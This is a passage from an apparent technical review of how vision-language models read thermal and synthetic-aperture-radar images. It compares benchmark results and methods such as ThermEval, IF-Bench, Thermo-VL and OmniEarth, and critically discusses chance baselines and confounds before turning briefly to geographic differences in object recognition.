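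A good score on rendered text is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles photographs, and weaker still for thermal or radar images. The chess design could be adapted to the flood scene by giving the agent a text table of buildings, roads and water, then a map drawn from that table, and finally the satellite image. Questions about which buildings lie beside a passable road would have the same answers in all three formats, as long as the satellite image shows every feature in the table. A drop in accuracy from the table to the map would suggest that the change of input format caused the errors, and a further drop on the satellite image would suggest that the agent had trouble recognising the objects.

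## How well do models trained on ordinary photographs read thermal images?

An ordinary camera records light that objects reflect, while a thermal camera records infrared radiation that they give off because they are warm. A typical thermal sensor covers wavelengths of about 7.5 to 13 micrometres and produces one number per pixel. Software turns the numbers into shades of grey or false colours, for example purple for cold and yellow for hot. A colour bar at the edge of the image may show the temperature each colour represents.

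A thermal image loses colour, most fine texture and, as with the Japanese stop sign, most printed text. In return, it shows differences in heat and works in complete darkness. Suppose a drone carries both kinds of camera over the flooded village from the earlier example at dusk, while there is still enough light for a photograph. The relief team asks five questions:

| Question | From the photograph | From the thermal image |
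|---|---|---|
| How many people are on the roof of house 4? | Three | Three |
| Which house is closest to the bridge? | House 9 | House 9 |
| What colour is the parked truck? | Red | The image doesn't show it |
| What weight limit is on the bridge sign? | 10 tonnes | The image doesn't show it |
| Has someone driven the truck recently? | The image doesn't show it | Yes, the bonnet is warm |

The first two answers should be the same from either image. A model can't determine the truck's colour or the weight limit from the thermal image, just as it can't answer the question about blue sheets in the SAR example. Which questions are answerable can change during the day, because a door and a wall at the same temperature merge into one shape in the thermal image.

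### From recognising a thermal image to reading a temperature

Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *ThermEval*, tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions. Their seven tasks run roughly from easy to hard:

1. Say whether an image is thermal or ordinary.
2. Do the same after a change of false colours.
3. Count the people in a street scene.
4. Find the colour bar and read its highest and lowest temperatures.
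5. Compare the temperatures of body parts, between two people or within one person.
6. Estimate a temperature in degrees at given coordinates, at a marked point or over a body part.
7. Estimate the temperature of body parts from 2, 6 and 10 feet away.

The temperature tasks use about 1,000 new images of 35 adults, with a measured temperature for every pixel.

Most recent models recognise thermal images almost perfectly. The test with recoloured images is weaker than it looks, because the scores suggest that every image in it is thermal. BLIP-2, an older model that calls everything thermal, scored 93% and 98% on the test's two image sets, while LLaVA-1.5 failed to recognise more than half of the recoloured images as thermal. Counting is harder, even for humans, who were off by 1.7 on average in one set of street scenes. Llama 3.2 was off by 2.8, and InternVL3-8B often answered 11 when it couldn't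 work out the number.

The next table gives results for tasks 5 and 6. The first two columns are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are average errors in degrees Celsius.

| Model | Comparing two people | Ranking body parts | Error at a marked point | Error over a body part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74 | 61 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 63 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3-38B | 48 | 41 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
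| Qwen2.5-VL (8B) | 44 | 32 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (8B), fine-tuned | 58 | 56 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| People | 84 | 54 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Guessing | 50 | 17 | – | – |

Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) beat the human annotators on everything in the table except comparing two people. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that current VLMs consistently fail at temperature reasoning, whatever their size, but that describes most of the open models better than it describes Gemini 3 Pro.

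A model can make only small errors in degrees without having read the image, though. ChartGemma, a small chart-reading model, did no better than chance at recognising thermal images or comparing two people. Yet its errors in task 7 were 1.0 to 1.2 degrees, slightly smaller than the human annotators' errors of about 1.2. ChartGemma could read the numbers at the ends of the colour bar, and skin temperatures vary little, so a plausible number within that range is rarely far off. The published tables have no baseline that always gives the same plausible temperature. When given the coordinates of a point, ChartGemma was off by 13.7 degrees on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.9, which is better evidence that Gemini can match a place in the image to a temperature.

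A few large mistakes can also make a model look much worse than it usually is. InternVL3-8B often misplaced the decimal point when reading the colour bar, turning 33.5 into 335. One such mistake in ten answers would add about 30 degrees to the average error, and the model's average error at given coordinates was 31.9 degrees. MiniCPM-V 2.6 sometimes added 200 to the temperatures on the bar. Both models also sometimes ignored the image and answered 37°C, normal body temperature, when asked about a body part.

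Explaining thermal images in the prompt helped models recognize what the images showed but didn't help much with reading temperatures. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's recognition score on one set from 71% to 96%, while the model's temperature error at given coordinates grew from 3.7 to 4.2 degrees. Fine-tuning worked better and roughly halved the error at marked points, but the fine-tuned model was still much worse than humans at comparing two individuals.

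### Scenes are easier than counts

Most uses of thermal cameras don't require a temperature in degrees. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *IF-Bench*, asked over 40 models 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images from 23 datasets. They put each question in English and in Chinese, with the options in four different orders, and averaged the eight results. Four of the models scored as follows, in per cent, where guessing would give 25:

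| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3.5-241B | Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scene | 93.3 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| Location of an object | 60.3 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Spatial relations | 49.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| Counting | 42.7 | 63.2 | 70.7 | 63.2 |
| Reading heat | 58.9 | 76.4 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Explaining heat | 88.6 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
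| Average of all ten types | 71.1 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 84.2 |

Models explain heat better than they read it, which seems odd, but the questions may be part of the reason. For example, a question about why several people have uniform heat signatures already states what the image shows, so the model only has to pick a sensible cause. The main results don't include a blind test, which would show how many of these questions a model can answer from the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also drafted most of the questions before people corrected them, which may have favoured things that VLMs can already see in infrared images.

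Neither IF-Bench nor ThermEval includes the same questions about ordinary photographs of the same scenes. A counting score of 63% therefore can't be attributed to the sensor alone, since VLMs also miscount crowds in photographs.

**Larger models** tend to score higher. Within model families, the correlation between size and score averages 0.76. It is stronger for counting (0.86) than for naming the scene (0.42), where even small models do well. A newer generation can matter as much as size. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.8%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B (78.1%), which is nine times larger. In ThermEval, larger versions of InternVL3 weren't consistently better at comparing temperatures, so extra size may help more with finding objects than with distinguishing small temperature differences.

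Having models write out their reasoning made little difference overall. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 models with and without it and found an average gain of 0.34 points. Reasoning raised scores by more than 4 points on both kinds of heat question and lowered them by 4.9 points on locating objects. With reasoning, all four Qwen3-VL models scored lower on average, while InternVL3.5 models from 2 to 38 billion parameters scored higher.

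Training on thermal images hasn't yet produced a clear improvement on IF-Bench. *Beyond Omni* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports 81.0% for UniSense-9B, a model built on Qwen3.5 and trained on eight extra kinds of sensor data, including thermal images. UniSense-9B scored about 2 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B overall but slightly lower on counting and spatial relations. The 2-point gap is smaller than the sampling error on 680 questions, which is about 3 points either way. The published score corresponds to 551 right answers out of 680, so it probably comes from asking each question once instead of eight times. The paper gives no IF-Bench score for Qwen3.5 itself, so it is unclear how much the thermal training added.

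### Translating heat into a photograph

If a VLM handles photographs best, one remedy is to translate infrared images into a similar form. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to do this without changing the VLM, called GenViP (Generative Visual Prompting). An image-editing model turns the infrared image into an ordinary-looking colour picture with the same layout. The VLM then receives both pictures and a short text about how infrared images work. To improve the translations, the team fine-tuned an open editing model on 50,000 pairs of photographs and thermal images, after discarding pairs whose outlines didn't match or that closely resembled IF-Bench images.

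They also tested the ingredients separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same questions each time:

| Input | Average | Counting | Recognising actions | Reading heat | Explaining heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 71.1 | 42.7 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.6 |
| Infrared and text | 71.2 | 42.7 | 71.9 | 62.5 | 93.0 |
| Translation only | 69.2 | 46.1 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 77.8 |
| Infrared and translation | 73.2 | 49.3 | 80.4 | 55.0 | 87.3 |
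| All three | 74.2 | 48.3 | 80.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

The translated image helps with questions about people and their actions but loses heat information. The improvement on heat questions comes from the text, and adding the translated image to the infrared image and text lowers the score for reading heat by 2 points. Three small InternVL3.5 models lost 5 to 9 points on that task with the full method, although their average scores rose. The overall benefit is smaller for larger models, falling from 4.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 0.7 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

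A bigger worry is that the editing model may invent content, a risk that *Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also raises. The model has to paint the truck some colour, but the infrared image contains no colour information. If it paints the truck blue, a VLM asked about the colour may answer "blue" with no sign of doubt, and the original infrared image can't correct the mistake. An invented roof over a collapsed house would be worse, though in that case the infrared image might show the damage.

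IF-Bench can't measure the harm from colours or signs that GenViP invents, because it excludes questions that the infrared image doesn't answer. Excluding them is sensible for a test of infrared understanding, but a better check for this harm would include them and count how often GenViP changes the model's response from "the image doesn't show it" to a confident answer.

### Adding a thermal stream to an existing model

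Thermo-VL avoids translation and feeds the thermal signal into the VLM directly. Thushara and colleagues start from Molmo-7B, an open model, and leave its image encoder and language model unchanged. They add a second encoder for thermal images and a module that combines the two streams:

1. The encoders turn the photograph and the thermal image into matching grids of visual tokens, so the n-th token in each grid covers the same part of the scene.
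2. Each thermal token collects information from the question and from the photograph through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on how relevant the other tokens are.
3. From the result, the module computes a correction ΔR for each token R of the photograph, and a gate α between 0 and 1.
4. The language model receives the corrected tokens:

R† = R + α · ΔR

The value of α sets how much of the correction is applied to Molmo's original token, from almost none when α is close to 0 to almost all when it is close to 1. If the team asks whether anyone is on the dark roof, the gates can add thermal information there and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

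The thermal encoder first learned to fill in infrared images with 75% of their patches hidden. Thushara and colleagues then trained its last four layers and the combining module on about 54,000 questions and answers. During this training, they covered a tenth of each photograph so that the model couldn't rely on photographs alone, and they penalised gates that settled at 0 or 1.

*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) has 1,624 yes-or-no questions on 29 pairs of photographs and thermal images. Half of the questions concern the photograph alone, and the other half come with both images. On the questions with both images, Molmo scored 60.84% and Thermo-VL 69.15%, where guessing would give 50%. Both scored 77.25% on the photograph-only questions, as one would expect if Thermo-VL processes photographs in the same way as Molmo.

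The gain is about 67 more correct answers out of 812. All the questions come from the same 29 scenes, so the gain could be quite different on new scenes. A model can also do well on single questions when its understanding is patchy. Moshtaghi and colleagues group the questions in fours, with each group testing one skill on one scene. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of their 19 models on the paired images, got 67.26% of single questions right but got all four right in only 17.24% of groups.

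It is also unclear how much of Thermo-VL's gain over Molmo comes from its design. Molmo had no thermal training and received the two images one after the other. On Thushara and colleagues' own benchmark, Thermo-VL-Bench, the full Thermo-VL model scored 88.96% on questions about both images, and Molmo scored 75.79%. Without attention to the question, the most important part of its module, Thermo-VL still scored 82.34%. About half of the gain therefore remains without that part, and some of it may come from the training data. There is no comparison with Molmo trained on the same questions with both images as separate inputs, which would help separate the effect of the design from that of the training data.

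### Does a second image make things worse?

One row in the results for Thermo-VL-Bench seems to contradict the case for combining sensors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher on thermal images than on photographs, and lowest of all when it had both:

| Model | Photograph | Thermal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.02 | 86.31 | 76.25 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 76.15 | 77.61 | 77.18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.97 | 78.67 | 85.89 |
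| Molmo-7B | 88.67 | 81.20 | 75.79 |
| Thermo-VL | 88.67 | 82.23 | 88.96 |

The three columns can't be compared directly, because GPT-5.1 wrote separate questions for the photograph, the thermal image and the two together. People then removed about a fifth of the questions. The thermal questions may be easier, since GPT-5.1 was told to write questions that suit the image. The questions about both images are meant to require both, which probably makes them harder. Qwen's higher score on thermal images (86.31, compared with 83.02 on photographs) therefore doesn't show that it reads them better, and its 76.25 on the two together doesn't show that adding the second image hurt its performance.

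Comparisons within a column are safer because every model gets the same questions. Qwen scores 7.6 points higher than LLaVA-NeXT on the thermal questions but 9.6 points lower on the questions that use both a thermal image and a photograph. Harder questions alone would probably lower both models' scores, but LLaVA-NeXT did better with both images than with thermal images alone. So Qwen seems to have some trouble with the two-image questions, either with matching the images or with the reasoning the questions require. Repeating the thermal questions with the photograph added would separate these explanations.

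Thermo-VL's abstract also claims strong gains on thermal images alone, but there the model beat Molmo by only 1 point.

### When the photograph gets worse

A second sensor should help most when the first one fails. Majeedi, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *DUALVISION*, built a module that combines photographs and infrared images for LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on photographs that they blurred, darkened or covered with artificial fog. Each token of the photograph takes in information only from infrared tokens close to the same place:

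z′_u = z_u + Σ α_uv · W · x_v

Here z_u is the photograph's token at position u, and x_v is the infrared token at position v. The sum runs over positions within r patches of u, the weights α_uv add up to 1, and W is a learned matrix. Three of these blocks run in sequence with r = 1, 2 and 3, so they combine each token with 5, 13 and 29 infrared tokens respectively (fewer at the edges). The language model receives one set of combined tokens instead of two sets, which cuts the computation for attention over the image tokens to about a quarter.

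During training, Majeedi and colleagues degraded a quarter of the photographs to push the model towards the infrared image. Their test has 500 yes-or-no questions, each with a clean photograph and with 12 degraded versions of it, while the infrared image stays the same. Every model in the table received both images:

| Model | Clean | Worst blur | Worst darkness | Worst fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
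| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.2 | 60.6 | 72.8 | 61.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.6 | 58.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.2 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 87.2 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| DUALVISION | 88.4 | 82.6 | 86.6 | 80.8 |

The questions stay the same, so the comparison between clean and degraded photographs is fair. Most of the added robustness comes from training. In the worst darkness, fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 13.7 points, and DUALVISION's way of combining the images added another 1.6. DUALVISION outscored the fine-tuned model in all 13 conditions, by at most 2.3 points.

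The accuracy of Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) fell close to chance even though it still had a clear infrared image. This may be partly because Majeedi and colleagues designed the questions to need details from the photograph as well. One published example is whether some wheelie bins are green. DUALVISION still answered correctly after the photograph was degraded, but the infrared image can't show colour, so the answer must have come from what remained of the photograph or from a learned expectation that such bins are green.

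Testing without images after fine-tuning could distinguish these possibilities. LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.8% without images before fine-tuning, so the questions alone don't reveal the answers to a model that hasn't been trained on them. But fine-tuning can teach a model patterns in the questions, as happened with the chest X-rays in Asadi and colleagues' experiment. The simulation also assumes that fog and darkness don't affect the infrared image, which Majeedi and colleagues acknowledge is idealised. Since only "yes" and "no" count as answers, a model gets no credit for saying that the photograph is too dark to show the colour of the bins.

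## How well do models carry object meanings from optical to radar images?

A house keeps roughly the same outline in a thermal image as in a photograph, but it may not in a radar image. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) records radar echoes instead of light or heat, so a tall building can appear in the wrong place and a flooded field can look brighter than a dry one. A model trained on photographs therefore has to learn a new appearance for nearly everything, even though the meaning of "house" or "river" stays the same.

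### How a radar image forms

A SAR satellite sends microwave pulses down at an angle to one side of its path and records the strength and timing of the echoes. The timing gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse. Combining echoes received at many points along the path gives a precise position in that direction, as a much longer antenna would. Software then draws each echo at the point that would be at the measured distance if the ground were flat.

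This goes wrong for a tower, because its top is closer to the satellite than its base. The echo from the top arrives earlier, so the software draws the top too near the satellite, an effect called layover. The tower also blocks the pulses from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a black area called radar shadow. For a tower of height h on level ground, and a look angle θ measured from the vertical,

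layover = h / tan θ

shadow = h · tan θ

In a radar image taken at an incidence angle of 55 degrees, a 20-metre tower appears to lean 14 metres towards the satellite and casts a 29-metre shadow on the other side. At 35 degrees the two lengths swap, so the same tower can look quite different on two passes.

In a radar image, brightness depends on how much of the pulse comes back, so calm water looks dark. A wall and the ground in front of it form a corner that sends the pulse straight back, which makes a bright line. A field under open water is usually dark, but crop stalks standing above the surface can form corners with the water and make the field brighter than before the flood.

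Radar images are also grainy because each pixel covers many small reflectors, whose echoes partly reinforce and partly cancel each other. This produces speckle, a random pattern of light and dark pixels that appears even over a uniform field. In a typical unfiltered image of such a field, the standard deviation of the intensity is as large as its mean. Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation but usually blurs fine detail.

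These effects invite particular mistakes:

| In the radar image | Possible cause | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth dark area | Calm water, tarmac or radar shadow | Flood water behind every tall building |
| Bright dots on a dark background | Metal tanks, ships or corners | City lights at night |
| Building stretched towards the satellite | Layover | A building that blocks the road |
| Grainy texture | Speckle | Rubble or gravel |
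| Field brighter than before a flood | Stalks standing in water | A dry field |

In the relief team's task, an agent that mistakes radar shadow for flood water may delete a dry road from the map and report that the trucks can't reach a house.

Preparing the image for a VLM removes more information. Fu and colleagues start with radar data that has a real and an imaginary part at each pixel, and convert it as follows:

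A = √(Re² + Im²)

P = 10 · log₁₀(A² + ε)

A is the strength of the echo, P is the same quantity in decibels, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. They cut off the lowest and highest 2% of values and stretch the rest over 256 shades of grey. Without the logarithm and the cut-offs, a few metal structures would make everything else look black. But the cut-offs vary by scene, so the same field can look darker or lighter depending on what surrounds it.

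Some published errors closely match those in the table. *SARLANG-1M* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of radar images with captions and questions, includes several from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model described storage tanks as "bright lights" in a night scene and a residential area as a person's hand. It also identified water in an optical image but missed it in the radar image of the same place. DeepSeek-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B described the storage tanks as a grid. These are selected examples from older, small models, so they don't show how common such errors are.

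### Matching the same place in two sensors

OmniEarth (Fu et al., March 2026) includes a more systematic test. The benchmark has 9,275 images from more than 400 cities, with 44,210 questions and instructions, many of which ask the same thing in five wordings. Its 28 tasks cover perception (12), reasoning (12) and robustness (4). Some images come from China's Jilin-1 satellites and had not been public before, so models are less likely to have trained on them.

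The 19 models are three image-text encoders for satellite images, ten general VLMs and six VLMs specialised in satellite images. General models did well at judging whole scenes. GPT-4o identified land cover correctly 89.3% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B got 88.6% of questions about spatial relations right. Models did much worse at outlining a described object precisely. EarthDial-RGB, one of the specialists, scored best, with a mean overlap of 23.0%.

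In the four robustness tasks, models judge whether cloud, snow or shadow affects an image, answer questions about degraded images, choose the descriptions that an image supports, and match an optical image to a radar image of the same place. The scores below are percentages. In the description task, a model gets half credit if it chooses only some of the correct descriptions and no wrong ones.

| Model | Image condition | Degraded images | Supported descriptions | Optical–SAR matching |
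|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.0 | 48.2 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 62.0 | 57.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.3 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.8 | 42.5 | 75.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.8 | 42.9 | 69.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 37.2 | 35.9 | 15.2 | 18.1 |
| GeoLLaVA-8K (specialised) | 24.8 | 23.6 | 19.9 | 27.6 |
| VHM-7B (specialised) | 27.1 | 37.8 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
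| GeoChat (specialised) | 25.8 | 25.3 | 31.0 | 25.9 |
| SkySenseGPT (specialised) | 24.9 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| EarthDial-MS (specialised) | 19.1 | 24.2 | 25.6 | 21.4 |
| EarthDial-RGB (specialised) | 35.9 | 39.6 | 37.8 | 20.0 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores say little about the strongest models of 2026. (The Claude model is Sonnet 4 in the results but Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the description of the experiment.)

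Fu and colleagues conclude that performance falls significantly on degraded images, but their tables give scores only for those images, so readers can't tell how far accuracy fell. General VLMs don't always score highest either. GeoRSCLIP, one of the satellite-image encoders, had the best score on degraded images, at 57.8%.

The matching task, called Semantic Consistency, has 300 groups, each with one optical image and three radar candidates. In some groups, none of the candidates matches. Fu and colleagues don't state the chance level. Random guessing would score 25% if "no match" is a fourth option, or 33% if the three candidates are the only options.

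The specialists' results fit a chance level of 25% better than one of 33%. If chance is 25%, guessing on 300 groups would usually score between about 20 and 30%. All six specialists fall in this range, with an average of 24.5%. If chance is 33%, all six did worse than expected from guessing, which would need an extra explanation, such as a bias towards certain answers. Either way, they show no sign of being able to match the images. GPT-4o clearly can, since its score is far above both levels.

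However, GPT-4o's success doesn't show that it understands the objects in a radar image. A coastline or road network has much the same shape in optical and radar images, so a model could match the two without recognising either as a coast or a road. The task also gets harder when the wrong candidates resemble the right one. A harbour is easier to pick out from forests than from other harbours. A model might recognise the water, ships and cranes in every image and still choose the wrong harbour.

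Matching also doesn't test whether a model gives the same answer from both sensors. The relief team needs to know whether the road beside the bridge is dry. A model can correctly pair the optical and radar images of that bridge but still call the road dry in one and flooded in the other.

OmniEarth contains radar images in other tasks too, including 140 of the 400 images for recognising built scenes and 22 of the 200 for land cover. The published scores combine results across sensors, so GPT-4o's 89.3% on land cover mostly reflects optical images. The paper attributes the 200 radar images in the task of drawing a box around an object to a dataset called MAR20, but its list of sources describes MAR20 as optical, so it is unclear how much radar the task contains.

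### Why do the specialists do worse?

Fu and colleagues suggest that models specialised for satellite images depend heavily on their training data and generalise poorly to unfamiliar sensors, although one would expect their training to give them an advantage with radar. The simplest explanation would be that they never saw radar images in training.

A lack of radar training data can't be the whole reason for poor matching. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by whether their documented training data include radar. It lists GeoChat as trained without radar and VHM as trained with it, yet VHM scored 26.1% on matching and GeoChat 25.9%. Some exposure to radar was evidently not enough, although radar images may have been a small part of VHM's training and may never have appeared beside optical ones.

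EarthDial is a less useful test. Chen and colleagues list it as trained with radar, but Cai, Wang and colleagues point out in *Earth-OneVision* (2026) that it consists of separate optical and non-optical models. EarthDial-RGB is presumably the optical one. EarthDial-MS, the multispectral version, also failed outside the radar task, producing no acceptable boxes in OmniEarth's grounding tests.

A second possible cause is the number of images. The matching task needs four, but Cai and colleagues list GeoChat, SkySenseGPT and the optical EarthDial as unable to take image sequences. Fu and colleagues may have supplied the images separately, which would have been an unfamiliar kind of input for these models, or combined them into one, which would have made each image smaller. Running the same task with optical candidates instead of radar ones would show how much of the failure comes from comparing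 several images.

The specialists also fail many questions that involve neither radar nor several images. On spatial relations in optical images, five of the six scored between 14.5 and 15.6%, while the general VLMs scored between 74.6 and 88.6%. Five different models are unlikely to get such similar scores by interpreting the images. They may be following a similar fixed pattern, such as picking the same letter each time. This would fit OmniEarth's blind test, where many specialists relied on text, and would also produce near-chance scores on matching.

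GeoChat and EarthDial-RGB don't fail every multiple-choice task. They identified land cover correctly 72.9% and 78.9% of the time. The models seem to do better on questions that closely resemble those they trained on. GeoChat and VHM were also poor at naming the type of image. On 140 questions with optical, radar, night-light and false-colour images, they scored 29.6% and 29.5%, compared with 87.1% for GPT-4o. A model that can't tell a radar image from a photograph is unlikely to interpret a dark patch differently in each.

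Model size explains some of the gap, though probably not most of it. General models with about 8 billion parameters scored 39 to 40% on matching, still well above the specialists. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's score by less than a point, and going from 8 to 38 billion raised InternVL3.5's by 8.4 points. Model age is harder to rule out as an explanation, because GeoChat builds on LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 date from 2025.

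GLM-4.6V's results are a reason not to treat the general and specialist models as two uniform groups. This recent general model got 81.0% of the questions about spatial relations right but scored 18.1% on matching, lower than any specialist. It also did very badly at picking supported descriptions. An unusual answer format or refusals could cause this pattern, and the scores alone don't distinguish these from a failure to read the images.

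The best way to find out whether specialised training does harm would be to compare each specialist with the model it was built from. OmniEarth doesn't include LLaVA-1.5, the model GeoChat was built from, so it can't show whether training on satellite images made GeoChat worse at matching or whether LLaVA-1.5 already couldn't do it.

### Learning from radar images and text

Radar images with descriptions are scarce because they need expert annotators. Wei and colleagues addressed this in two ways when they built SARLANG-1M, which has 118,331 radar images from more than 59 cities and about 1.1 million captions and questions. For 13,346 of the radar images, they had an optical image of the same place, which BLIP, CLIP and GPT-4o described. People then removed mistakes and references to colour before attaching the text to the radar image. For most of the others, they used fixed templates to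 turn existing boxes around ships, aircraft, cars, tanks, bridges and harbours into questions.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAR-TEXT* that a description of an optical image can name things that radar doesn't show. They used a language model to rewrite such captions to suit radar, as part of a set of more than 130,000 image-caption pairs. Removing "red" from "a red truck" is easier than noticing that the truck is too small to make out, or that it had driven away before the radar satellite passed. Training on captions that keep these errors could teach a model to report objects without evidence. Captions made from bounding boxes with templates avoid this risk but cover only a few types of object.

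Fine-tuning on SARLANG-1M raised caption scores considerably. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CIDEr score on short captions, for example, rose from 2.9 to 70.1 (the scale differs from OmniEarth's). Much of this gain could come from learning the captions' style. HCNet, an older type of captioning network trained from scratch, scored 239, and a fine-tuned BLIP scored 227. Wei and colleagues note that BLIP had written most of the short reference captions, which helps explain its high score.

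Questions with definite answers are a better measure. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, by up to 40 points, with results comparable to those of human experts. Radar images are hard for people too, so a model that matches the experts may still be unreliable.

About 45% of the questions in the collection ask whether something is present, so the answer is "yes" or "no". Many others have five or six possible answers, so random guessing would score roughly 30% overall. A model that learned which answers are common could do better without using the images. Testing the model without images after fine-tuning would show how much of the gain depends on radar.

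The test also provides little evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar places. One of the image sources, SpaceNet6, covers only the port of Rotterdam. Wei and colleagues put 70% of the images from such sources into the training set and the rest into the test set, so a model is likely to train on some parts of the port and answer questions about others.

Chen and colleagues compared 40 VLMs and found that those trained mainly on radar did not significantly outperform those trained on a mixture of sensors that included radar. They attribute this mostly to a shortage of public, annotated radar data. However, they took the results from the models' original papers, which used different tests and training data, so the comparison can't show whether the cause is the data shortage or a real benefit of training on several sensors together.

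### Optical satellite images as a bridge

Some researchers divide the change from photographs to radar into two steps. A street-level photograph differs from a radar image in both viewpoint and sensor, whereas an optical satellite image differs only in sensor. A model can therefore learn what houses and harbours look like from above before it learns how radar shows them. In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) train their image encoder first on optical satellite images and then on about 1.4 million radar captions. The method of He and colleagues also uses optical satellite images as an intermediate step.

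Cai and colleagues extend this approach to more sensors. Their model, Earth-OneVision, has about 2 billion parameters and accepts optical, radar, infrared and multispectral images, as well as image sequences and video. It uses the same encoder for radar and optical images. It is trained first on ordinary scenes, then on optical satellite images, and then on data from the other sensors, with about 34 million questions and answers in total.

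Earth-OneVision scored 80.68% on SARLANG-Bench, a set of questions about radar images, over 7 points higher than models with 7 billion parameters. A small model with a shared encoder can therefore answer many radar questions, so that architecture isn't a fundamental obstacle. The staged training may explain the lead, but so may the amount and variety of data. Training the same model on the same data in random order would test the effect of the stages.

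The 80.68% score also doesn't measure how much accuracy Earth-OneVision loses when it switches from optical images to radar, because there is no matching score on optical images of the same places. Cai and colleagues report 81.94% on EarthMind-Bench questions that require reasoning across sensors. A high score there is useful to a relief team that has both images, but it doesn't show that the model would give the same answer if cloud left only the radar image.

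### Finding objects with either sensor

An agent has to locate an object as well as name it. *OptiSAR-Net++* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that takes an optical or radar image and a description of an object, such as "the large ship in the upper left", and draws a box around that object. It produces only boxes, so it isn't a VLM. It compares the description with many regions of the image and returns the best match. Parts of the network specialise in different visual patterns, and each image patch goes to the two parts that suit it best.

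Their test set, OptSAR-RSVG, has 46,825 images and 90,148 descriptions with boxes. The table shows the share of boxes, in per cent, that reach an overlap (IoU) of 0.5 and of 0.9, along with the average overlap:

| Sensor | Overlap of at least 0.5 | Overlap of at least 0.9 | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | 90.4 | 68.9 | 83.2 |
| Radar | 94.7 | 37.2 | 81.9 |

The model finds the right object slightly more often in radar images but draws much less precise boxes around it. The higher success rate doesn't mean radar makes objects easier to find, because the optical images contain 14 types of object, while the radar images contain only ships and transmission towers. The two sets of images also show different places, so no ship appears in both.

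The training may even make it harder for the model to learn a shared meaning for objects in optical and radar images. Tang and colleagues add "Optical" or "SAR" to every object name, so each description identifies the sensor. During training, they also swap the two words to create wrong descriptions that the model must reject. This teaches it to treat optical ships and radar ships as different things. The method is a sensible way to avoid confusion between the sensors, but a test of transfer would train the model on optical ships and check whether it finds ships in radar images.

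The scores may also be somewhat too high. Tang and colleagues added flipped and rotated copies of images for rare object types before splitting the data into training and test sets, so a test image could be a mirror image of a training image.

Tests that removed components of the design suggest that the specialised parts of the network contribute little. Adding deliberately wrong descriptions during training raised the average overlap from 76.4% to 81.6%, and adding the specialised parts as well raised it only to 82.3%. The wrong descriptions include swapped directions as well as swapped sensors, so most of the first gain could come from learning to tell left from right.

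SARLANG-1M's paired optical images could be used to test more directly whether models carry object meanings over to radar. Researchers could ask a model whether there is a bridge, where it is, and whether water covers the road beside it, once with the optical image and once with the radar image. Experts would first remove questions that can't be answered from the radar image. Comparing each pair of answers would show how often they agree and how often both are correct. Asking the model to draw a box around the bridge would show whether it had found the same one both times. Questions about ships or floods would need images taken close together in time, since a ship can leave or water can recede between images.

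## Why does accuracy on everyday scenes differ between countries?

A change of country can lower accuracy even when the camera stays the same. Some of the first clear evidence came from photographs of household objects. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems, including five commercial services from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if any of the system's top five labels matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. For example, all six systems labelled a bar of soap from Nepal as food.

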